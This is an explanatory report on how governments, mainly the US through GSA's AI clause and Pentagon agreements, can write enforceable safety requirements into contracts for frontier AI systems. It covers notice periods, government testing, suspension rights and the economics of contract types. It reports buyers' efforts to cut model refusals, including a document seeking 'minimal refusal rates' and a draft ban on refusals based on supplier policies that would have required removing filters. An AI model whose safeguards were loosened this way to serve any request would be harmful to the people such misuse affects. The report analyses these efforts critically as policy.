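# Writing enforceable safety requirements into government contracts for frontier AI systems

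## What does a government buy when it buys a frontier AI system, and what makes a requirement enforceable?

Governments have only recently started buying frontier AI systems, which are products built on the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In August 2025 the federal government opened its main civilian purchasing catalogue to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Purchase contracts have since become one of the main ways the United States decides how these systems may behave and what officials may do with them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it a poor substitute for legislation, partly because a contract binds only the parties who signed it.

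### What the supplier delivers

In the simplest arrangement, the agency buys access to the model and receives no copy of it. The model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and officials send it text and files over a network and get answers back. The agency pays for what it uses. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced such an agreement with OpenAI that was due to take effect on October 1, 2026. It runs for 27 months and charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, at a 50% discount and with no minimum order. GSA treats changes to the product as part of what agencies buy. When it added Claude to its catalogue in 2025, it promised agencies "continuous updates as new capabilities are released," as the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

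Officials may also use a model through another company's product. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform for intelligence and targeting, used Claude for a time. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the Pentagon moved Maven to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from xAI, faster than both. Maven's name and supplier stayed the same, but the model that writes its answers changed, so a buyer could have learned very little about Maven in September from a safety test done in January.

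On classified networks, a developer may be unable to see how its own model is used. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 release from the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the War Department), lists eight companies that will put their products on such networks. They include the model developers OpenAI and Google, the cloud provider Oracle and the chipmaker NVIDIA. How much a developer can see depends on the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's suit against the department, records as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into its model once a national security system runs it and cannot directly see how the military uses it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), by contrast, describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI itself runs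 the "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the deployment.

Some deals include people as well as software. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The papers provide for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, and for the Pentagon and its suppliers to share information with each other.

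### Who has a contract with whom

An agency usually gets a frontier AI system through more than one firm. A developer trains the model, a cloud host runs it, and an integrator builds it into the product the agency uses. One company may fill several of these roles. In November 2024, Anthropic, the developer, joined with Amazon Web Services, the cloud host, and Palantir, the integrator, to supply defense and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

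Contracts in this chain usually link adjacent parties. The agency signs with one firm, the prime contractor, which signs with its own suppliers. The agency and the developer may have no agreement with each other about the use in question.

| How the model arrives | Who signs with the agency | Where the developer's duties come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, bought direct | The developer | Its own contract with the agency |
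| Hosted access, through a reseller or cloud marketplace | The reseller or cloud company | Its agreement with that company |
| Inside an integrator's product | The integrator | Its license or subcontract with the integrator |
| On a classified network | Any of these firms, depending on the network | Whichever agreement covers that deployment |

A government can buy the same model in two of these ways at once. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. In July 2025 Anthropic also won an agreement directly with the Pentagon. Tillipman points out that a developer's direct agreement may not fully determine how the military uses its model in the field, because a separate commercial agreement between the developer and an integrator may govern that use.

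A government can bind subcontractors through a flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to impose a clause on them. GSA's new AI clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, includes one. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that prime contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a language model handling government data. The clause does not apply where a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems. The Justice Department made a similar distinction in Anthropic's lawsuit. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that the Department of War's blacklisting of Anthropic covered work in which the company was a formal subcontractor, but not a contractor's use of Claude under a general license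 to write software for a national security system. A model can therefore write code for a government system even if its developer has no contractual duty to the government.

### Three routes to a contract

A US agency ordinarily buys through a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The FAR supplies standard clauses and procedures, and it gives the government powers that few private buyers have, such as ending a contract for its own convenience. A contracting officer has the authority to sign, change and end the contract on the government's behalf, and a statute governs disputes. Agencies have been adopting a rewritten FAR through "class deviations", which are agency-wide departures from the published text, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) issued its own for parts 1 through 53.

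An agency in a hurry can instead place an order under the Multiple Award Schedule, a long-term government-wide contract that GSA negotiates in advance with approved vendors. The FAR still applies, but GSA has already settled the main terms, which saves the agency months of negotiation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Every agency that orders from the schedule gets the safety clause GSA negotiated, or none if GSA left it out.

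An other transaction agreement is not subject to the FAR, and the two sides negotiate most of its terms, including how to resolve disputes. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had vetted the four companies' models for safety before the awards, but did not get a full answer. The terms have since diverged. Biddle found a section headed "System Oversight" in a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement, which the Pentagon had blacked out entirely. The papers released for Google and xAI contained no such section.

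Public buyers outside the US federal government have close equivalents of the schedule but fewer of the other transaction agreement. British departments, for example, buy much of their cloud software through framework agreements whose main terms a central body sets in advance. European Union law generally requires a new competition before a buyer substantially changes a running contract, so leaving the safety terms for later is risky there. American states follow their own purchasing laws, and their contracts contain little that is specific to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability.

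### Safety requirements and use restrictions

Safety requirements and use restrictions get mixed up in public argument about these contracts. A safety requirement is a duty that the buyer places on the supplier about how the system behaves, is tested, is secured or is changed. For example, GSA's clause requires the contractor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause's rules on safeguarding government data. A use restriction is a limit that the supplier places on what the buyer may do with the system. For example, OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon bar the department from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans.

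An agency that wants to enforce a safety requirement has to find out what the supplier is doing with the model, while a supplier that wants to enforce a use restriction has to find out what the agency is doing with it, possibly on a secret network. The district court called Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them.

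When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, the buyer sees a property of the product, while the developer may see a use restriction that enforces itself. A buyer can try to use the contract to reduce these refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both maintain that this was a draft and that the signed agreement has no such wording. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, so the public record does not settle whether the signed agreement included the phrase. Either way, the phrase is weak drafting because it does not specify which requests to measure the rate on or what rate would count as minimal.

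### When a requirement is enforceable

A legally valid safety requirement changes behavior only if it meets four conditions. It must be definite enough that two fair-minded readers would agree on whether the supplier had met it. Someone besides the supplier must be able to observe a breach. Someone with the legal right to act on the breach must have a motive to do so. And the remedy must arrive in time to matter.

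The term "the system shall be safe" specifies no task, level of risk or tolerable error rate. All large language models sometimes produce answers that their makers did not intend, so depending on how strictly the term is read, either every supplier is in breach on the first day or none ever is. The other conditions then fail too. The agency cannot observe a breach because it has no description of one. A contracting officer may have the right to act but will hesitate to rest a case on one adjective, especially if colleagues like the product. One official told Vincent of refusing to see any staff member whose work had not been through AI at least once, and an office like that will not be quick to suspend the tool. If the matter did reach a tribunal, the judges would be deciding what "safe" had meant long after the harm. The term would do little to prevent a disaster, though it has some value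 to a lawyer arguing about blame afterwards.

GSA's 72-hour notice requirement is easier to enforce because it sets a specific deadline and names a particular official to receive the notice, though the word "material" leaves some room for argument. It also allows a quick remedy, since an agency that hears of a violation within three days can stop sending data. Its weakness is that the agency relies on the supplier, which will usually know of a violation first. If the supplier keeps quiet, the agency will learn of the missing notice only through an audit, a leak or some visible damage.

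A term about the model itself can be even tighter. Suppose a contract names one version of a model and requires the supplier to show, before the agency has to pay, that this version refuses at least 98% of a fixed list of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. This is an acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer has to accept it or pay for it. The agency can run the 1,000 requests itself, the contracting officer can withhold the money, and the remedy comes before anyone relies on the system. The term meets all four conditions when the contract is signed.

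The central difficulty in writing safety into these contracts is that a term precise enough to enforce at signing soon becomes obsolete. The supplier retires the version named in the contract. The 1,000 requests end up in training data, so a high score no longer means much, or attackers discover phrasings that are not on the list. Michael told reporters that the lead among AI companies changes every month, "maybe every week", but GSA's agreement with OpenAI lasts 27 months, and some state contracts last a decade or more. Policy changes too. OpenAI signed its first Pentagon agreement in July 2025, accepted an expanded version on February 6, 2026, amended it again on February 27, and announced further wording on surveillance on March 2. "The system shall be safe" would have remained applicable through all these changes because it commits no one to anything specific.

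One answer is to freeze the standard. OpenAI says its agreement does this for the laws it cites, which apply "as they exist today" even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens them. Tillipman doubts that anyone can judge how well the freeze works without the agreement's full text. Freezing a legal standard is appealing because the Pentagon is a party to the contract and can rewrite its own policies. Freezing a technical standard, however, could hold the supplier to a test written for a model that the agency no longer uses.

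## What do the AI clauses governments use today require?

A buyer who expects technical standards to go out of date can instead set procedural requirements, such as when the supplier must report a change, who may test the system and who may switch it off. GSA's AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, largely takes this approach. It doesn't specify any test a model must pass or score it must reach. It also covers much besides safety, including who owns government data, where a model comes from and whether its answers lean politically. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before settling the final text, and suppliers won most of the arguments over the changes.

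### Instructions from the budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies should buy AI. These bind the agencies, so a supplier has no obligations under them until an agency puts a matching term into a contract. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchasing in general. It directs agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, to avoid depending on a single supplier, and to prefer American AI. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), M-26-04 also added documentation and disclosure duties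 for AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

Both policies still applied while GSA was finishing its clause. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of firms that sell to the government, cited M-25-22 in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The memorandum calls for "clear and specific requirements", and the Coalition thought GSA's draft was too vague about when it applied. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that in October the executive order still limited how far GSA could loosen its terms on political neutrality.

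GSA released its first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, as part of a routine update to the Multiple Award Schedule, and gave the public two weeks to respond. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the clause surprising and noted that GSA had bypassed traditional rulemaking. GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A second draft followed on June 17 and drew more than 75 comments. GSA announced the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, which makes it agency policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) explained that contracting officers had to use the clause in new contracts from October 19 and may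 choose to add it to existing ones.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Contracts under which a language model processes government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | An absolute duty to follow them | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
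| Reporting a breach of the clause | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |
| Companies further up the chain | The contractor answers for them all | Four flow-down clauses, one for each role | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |

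### The license and the ban on refusals

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from using the supplier's "discretionary policies" as grounds to refuse a request. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* pointed out that the draft appeared soon after federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute that reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded Claude for "all lawful purposes". GSA's draft would have extended much the same demand to civilian purchasing.

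GSA wrote that the ban on refusals would not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Refusals learned in training would therefore have remained. Suppliers would instead have had to remove the filters that block a request before the model answers it and the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. These are the safeguards that suppliers can adapt fastest. They can adjust them within hours when somebody finds a new way to misuse a model, whereas retraining takes much longer. Another paragraph of the same draft obliged suppliers to report changes that weakened "safety guardrails", so a supplier could have had to report a change that the government had just required.

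The draft allowed the parties to an individual order to revise the paragraph containing the license and the ban, so they could have agreed to soften them. It did not give them the same freedom over the unbiased AI principles.

Contractors' lawyers objected mainly on commercial grounds. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* argued that an irrevocable license conflicted with the FAR's principles for buying commercial products, and that vendors might respond with costlier government-only versions. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) noted that GSA had removed both provisions by June. The June license covered only the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract. GSA explained its revisions in general terms. A spokesperson told Will that they reduced duplicated burdens and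 improved "commercial workability".

A supplier's usage policy and filters can therefore remain in effect alongside the clause wherever they do not conflict with it. An agency that wants the right to use a system for any lawful purpose has to negotiate for it, as the Pentagon has done in its own agreements.

### What is left of "unbiased AI"

In March GSA asked suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep a model truthful and politically neutral, and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but made the duty stricter by requiring the contractor to "ensure" that the model followed the principles. The Coalition answered that no existing model can guarantee true answers, and that a contracting officer could not test for terms such as "neutral" and "ideological dogmas". In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*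 (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation had objected to the March version for different reasons. It feared that the government would end up with suppliers "selected for political compliance rather than technical excellence", and that later administrations of either party would exploit the precedent.

The final text drops most of this wording, including the prohibition on building partisan judgments into a model. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask factual questions, and to have it acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the change, saying it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, "both technically and contractually".

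Two provisions remain from the earlier version of the GSA clause. The government may still ask suppliers how they test against the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of those principles from the clause. It may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject a supplier whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought that even the milder accuracy wording left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than before.

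These provisions do not define a breach clearly. Accuracy can at least be measured on questions with known answers, but the supplier only has to make a reasonable effort, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. To win a dispute, the agency would have to show that the supplier had not tried hard enough, and most of the evidence would be in the supplier's files.

### Which purchases and suppliers the clause reaches

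The March draft could have applied to a consultant who used a chatbot to tidy up a report. The final text applies when the government is buying a language model, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that carries out tasks in several steps) or a similar product, if the model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out. The clause's coverage has broadened in one respect since June. The second draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products "such as a word processor", and the Coalition wanted GSA to extend that exemption to business software in general. The final text instead expressly covers document and productivity tools that use language models. That makes sense for safety, since many officials will first use a frontier model through their word processor.

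The June draft would not automatically cover some of the most consequential purchases. Alston & Bird described it as intended for GSA's government-wide contract vehicles, including the schedule. The Pentagon's other transaction agreements with the frontier developers include a GSA clause only if the parties write it in.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by ticking a box, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. Without such a rule, a supplier could promise in the contract to give notice of changes but reserve the right in its online terms to make them without notice. The Coalition asked GSA to limit the override to terms about the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, arguing that a reseller might otherwise owe duties that the developer's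 own terms prevented it from performing.

That argument is strongest for small resellers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its upstream AI provider's compliance with every provision. The June draft tried to divide responsibility among four roles: the developer that trains a model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. The Coalition replied that large AI companies sell on terms they will not negotiate and do not issue compliance statements for individual customers. It proposed, among other alternatives, that GSA agree on terms with the frontier developers itself and publish a list of those that had accepted. This is a good idea, since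 GSA has bargaining power that a small reseller lacks and already deals directly with several of them.

GSA narrowed the duty. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and the flow-down applies only to those that handle government data. Nvidia had urged this in its comments, where its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

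Nvidia's principle works for confidentiality rules, because a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works less well for safety. When an integrator hosts an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run) on its own servers, the developer never receives government data, so it appears to fall outside the clause's definition of a subcontractor. Yet the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests and probably knows the most about how those refusals fail. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable, and it may be right that nobody can impose duties on a company that has only put a file online. In that case, the integrator has to do the testing that would otherwise be the developer's responsibility, and the agency should write this into the order.

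### Notices of change

The clause's rule on harmful changes is the closest it comes to a safety requirement for the model itself. The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a "material change" that materially increases bias in the output, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary by a writer on AI operations, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what negative effects it found.

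This duty is only partly definite. Most people would agree that a supplier had weakened a guardrail if it removed a filter against requests for malware. They might disagree about a new version that refuses fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, and the double use of "material" favors the supplier in such a case. The bigger problem is that the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the change, so they may never begin for a supplier that does not measure its guardrails after an update. This gives suppliers a reason not to measure them, unless something else in the contract requires it. An order could solve this by requiring the supplier to run a fixed set of safety tests after each update and send the agency all the results.

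The notice can also come too late to prevent harm. As Zava points out, a deadline that runs from identification gives no advance warning, and an agency might use a weakened model for weeks before hearing of it. The June draft separately required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing the model or its developer. The Coalition objected that a contractor often learns of such changes from the developer's published release notes, if at all, and asked GSA to require notice only of what the contractor knew or could reasonably discover.

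Under the final text, a contractor retiring a model must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days if the new version is a major one, or 15 days if it is minor. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor when it becomes available. The 30-day period is a reasonable request, given that Anthropic, as Zava notes, gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of its Sonnet model on November 30. The overlap is the best timed of the clause's protections because it lets an agency find faults before it depends on the new model. But an agency will benefit only if it has its own tests ready to run, as Zava points out.

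GSA also narrowed the duty to report breaches, limiting it to material violations. The June draft had required notice within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence", which the Coalition predicted would lead to many reports about missed paperwork. The narrower duty should make each notice more useful.

Both drafts had a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, which they defined by reference to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. That law covers threats to information and computer systems. If a model gives a user workable instructions for a weapon, no file has leaked and no network has been breached, so the supplier could reasonably conclude that it had no incident to report. The Coalition noticed this gap while complaining about overlapping reports to several agencies, and asked GSA to define AI incidents as their own category, which safety advocates would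 also have good reason to want.

### Government tests and the power to suspend

The clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The government can run them on the system officials use, which matters because an integrator's filters and instructions can make a product behave quite differently from the bare model. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools for these assessments, whereas the March draft had made supplying them an absolute duty.

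The data rules help keep these tests useful. Under the March draft, the government's questions and methods counted as government data, which the supplier could not use for training, and the government had no duty to disclose them. The June draft kept the ban on training with government data. A supplier that stored the questions during one test and trained on them before the next would break the contract, so a private test should stay informative longer than a public one. An agency would still have trouble proving such a breach, so it would be wise to replace some of the questions each time.

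A right to test lets an agency find a model's faults, but it does not set a standard the model must meet. If an agency finds that a new version helps with twice as many cyberattack requests as the old one, that result does not by itself put the supplier in breach. To withhold payment or terminate for cause, the agency needs some other term that the result violates. The agency could add such a term to the order, for example by requiring each new version to refuse at least as large a share of the agency's test requests as the version it replaces.

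Without such a term, the agency can still stop using the model. The drafts let the government suspend use until the supplier resolved "performance issues", which a supplier might have read as requiring a performance problem. GSA's final wording allows suspension "at any time", one of the few changes in the government's favor. This is the clause's most enforceable term because the agency need not prove a breach or wait for a tribunal. If the agreement charges by the token, suspension also immediately cuts off the supplier's income from that agency.

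The suspension clause's weak point is that an office that depends on a model will be slow to suspend it. The clause also doesn't tie suspension to safety. An official could suspend a model because it failed a test on biological weapons or because its answers annoyed a minister's office or a member of Congress, and the supplier would have little basis in the clause for objecting in either case.

### What a failed supplier pays

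If the government ends an order for cause, the supplier may have to pay the costs of decommissioning the system (taking it out of service). In both drafts, a supplier could owe these costs only for breaching the unbiased AI principles, for example if its model lectured users about politics. Under this provision, the supplier would not have owed them if its model had lost its protections against requests for help with cyberattacks.

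The March draft had no cap and gave the supplier no chance to fix the fault. The June draft added written notice, a chance to fix the fault and a cap, but left each contracting officer to set the percentage. The Coalition complained that bidders could not price a risk of unknown size, and asked for a standard figure. GSA set the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order.

The cap makes the remedy definite and rather small. On a $2 million order, the supplier risks at most $500,000, however much the agency spends on replacing the system. The cap also depends only on the price of the order, regardless of what the model does. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1, and a cap of 25 cents would not deter anyone. A frontier developer has more to fear from losing the government as a customer or from the publicity.

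### Duties about data and origin

The clause's rules on data are generally tighter than its rules on safety. When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government, and must document the deletion in writing. This explicitly includes fine-tuned weights, embeddings (numerical representations of documents), indexes and caches, so erasing the uploaded files alone is not enough. The Coalition asked GSA to let backups expire on their normal schedule, but the final duty still covers them. The clause specifies exactly what the supplier must delete, but the agency has to trust the supplier's record that the deletion took place.

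One provision on records does serve safety. For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved and its choices between models, to the extent the system records them. An investigator could use this to work out how an agent deleted the wrong database. GSA's clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It also lets a contractor that lacks the feature at award develop it afterwards on a best-effort basis.

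The rules on origin changed more than any others. GSA's March version would have prohibited every AI component that a foreign entity had made or controlled, which is hard to reconcile with how programmers around the world build on one another's free software. The June draft asked contractors to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the potential exclusion of open-source AI. The final text exempts contractors from passing the foreign-control rules down to fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, but the exemption does not cover models with only public weights. There is a security argument for this distinction, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model more thoroughly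 for tampering. But a rule on origin does not establish how a model behaves, and American models can have weak guardrails too.

### European and Australian model clauses

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI are voluntary for public buyers. The European Commission's network of public buyers published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for others. The full set requires the supplier to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them throughout the system's life. The supplier must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that the parties agree on beforehand, and cooperate when the buyer audits its compliance.

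GSA's clause doesn't include that continuing duty to look for risks, which would help with a supplier that avoids discovering that its guardrails have weakened. The European approach also gives auditors something to check, because the contract contains a threshold and the supplier has to keep technical documentation. It is harder to apply to frontier AI because the supplier assesses risks against an "intended purpose". A city buying software to rank benefit claims can state the purpose in a sentence, but a ministry buying a general assistant for 10,000 officials cannot. If the ministry writes "general office work", the supplier's risk assessment will be similarly vague.

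Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the federal government's technology purchasing, also publishes optional clauses. When a seller uses AI to deliver some other service, the clauses are mainly meant to ensure that the buying agency knows about the AI and agrees to it. When a seller supplies or builds an AI system for the agency, they also cover risk management, testing, human oversight and records that the agency can examine. GSA made a similar distinction when it removed contractors' internal use of AI from its clause, but the Australian clauses still impose a lighter duty to disclose such use.

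GSA's text is more concrete than the European clauses about changes to a hosted model already in use. Under the European clauses, the test is whether a modification affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. That test is sound for software that changes once a year, but laborious to apply to a model that changes every few weeks. GSA sets periods of seven, 15 and 30 days, which give officials specific dates to track. The European clauses also leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A buyer who attaches them to a supplier's standard terms may therefore get a detailed duty to manage risk, but only the remedies in those terms if the supplier breaches it.

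## Which type of contract suits requirements that will change?

How an agency pays its supplier affects what happens when a safety requirement has to change. Suppose officials decide, a year into a contract, that their model needs a new test of whether it gives users help with biological weapons. Someone has to write and run the test, and the supplier may have to adjust its safeguards until the model passes. Under some contracts the supplier does this work and bills for it, while under others it can decline to start until the two sides agree on a price.

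Economists have studied the choice of contract type mainly in construction and weapons purchases. Their theory favors a fixed price when the buyer can describe the whole job in advance, and looser terms when the job is likely to change. Safety requirements for frontier AI will almost certainly change, yet US rules push agencies toward fixed prices for this kind of purchase. An agency therefore needs a way to pay for changing safety work within a mostly fixed-price contract.

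### Who bears which risk

A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, so the supplier takes the loss if the work costs more than expected and keeps the savings if it costs less. Charging by the token is a version of this. The supplier bears the risk that tokens become more expensive to produce, and the agency bears the risk that its staff use more of them.

A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. The agency bears the risk of overruns up to a ceiling. The supplier exceeds that ceiling at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves. The fee is a fixed sum in the simplest version. Federal law forbids a fee set as a percentage of costs, which would reward the supplier for spending more.

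A time-and-materials contract pays a fixed hourly rate that includes profit, and repays the cost of materials. The agency bears the risk that the job takes longer than planned, again up to a ceiling. *FAR Overhaul*, the official text of the rewritten FAR, warns that this arrangement gives the supplier no profit motive to work efficiently, so the agency has to supervise.

An incentive contract adjusts the supplier's profit by a formula. Reynolds (1989), in *Relational Contract*, gives an example with a target cost of $100,000, a target profit of $15,000 and a ceiling price of $125,000. The government and the supplier split any difference from the target cost 60/40. If the work costs $90,000, the supplier earns an extra $4,000. If it costs $110,000, the supplier loses $4,000 of its profit. Above about $116,670, the supplier bears all further costs. Under an award-fee contract, officials instead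 review the supplier's work at set intervals and decide how much of a bonus it has earned.

| Type | What the agency pays | Who bears an overrun | If the agency wants a new safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | A price set in advance | Supplier | The parties negotiate a price for the extra work |
| Cost-plus | Allowable costs and a fee | Agency, up to a ceiling | The supplier bills its costs, and the parties may adjust the fee |
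| Time-and-materials | Hourly rates, and materials at cost | Agency, up to a ceiling | The supplier bills the extra hours |
| Fixed-price incentive | A target price, adjusted by formula | Both, then the supplier alone | The parties negotiate new targets |
| Award fee | A bonus on top of a fixed price or costs | Depends on the underlying contract | Officials can take the supplier's cooperation into account in the next bonus |

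### A model of the choice

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built a formal model of the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, reduced it to a short formula with these ingredients:

- τ (tau), between 0 and 1, is how complete the contract is. It is the share of all the necessary instructions that the buyer writes down, and also the probability that the contract covers whatever happens.
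- T is the complexity of the project, which one can think of as the number of instructions a complete contract would need.
- d(τ, T) is the cost of writing the instructions. Extra completeness costs more on a more complex project.
- y is the type of contract, 0 for fixed-price and 1 for cost-plus.
- c(y) is the cost of production.
- v is the value of the project to the buyer if the contract covers what happens, and v(y) is its value if a gap appears and the parties have to change the plan.

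The buyer chooses τ and y to make the following as large as possible:

τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T)

Production costs less under a fixed price (c(0) < c(1)) because a supplier that keeps its savings tries harder to make them. But an unforeseen change destroys more value under a fixed price (v(0) < v(1)). The supplier knows what the change will cost it and the buyer doesn't, so they haggle and lose some of the benefit. Under cost-plus they have much less to haggle over, since the supplier gets its costs back either way.

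Suppose the project is worth 100 to the buyer if all goes to plan. After a gap, it is worth 60 under a fixed-price contract and 85 under a cost-plus contract. Production costs 50 under fixed price and 60 under cost-plus. Suppose also that τ is fixed for now, so writing the contract costs the same either way. If the chance of a gap is p, the fixed-price contract is worth 50 − 40p to the buyer and the cost-plus contract is worth 40 − 15p. The fixed-price contract is better only if p is below 40%, which is the extra production cost under cost-plus (10) divided by the extra value that cost-plus preserves after a gap (25). At a 20% chance of a gap, the fixed-price contract is worth 42 and the cost-plus contract 37. At 60%, they are worth 26 and 31.

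In the full model the buyer also chooses τ, and has more reason to write a thorough contract under a fixed price, because each gap then costs 40, compared with 15 under cost-plus. Suppose that writing the contract costs Tτ²/2, where T is the complexity. At a complexity of 40, the best fixed-price contract covers every contingency and is worth 30 to the buyer, while the best cost-plus contract covers only 37.5% of contingencies and is worth about 27.8. At a complexity of 80, the best fixed-price contract covers half the contingencies and is worth 20, while the best cost-plus contract covers about 19% and is worth 26.4. The buyer should switch to cost-plus at a complexity of about 46.

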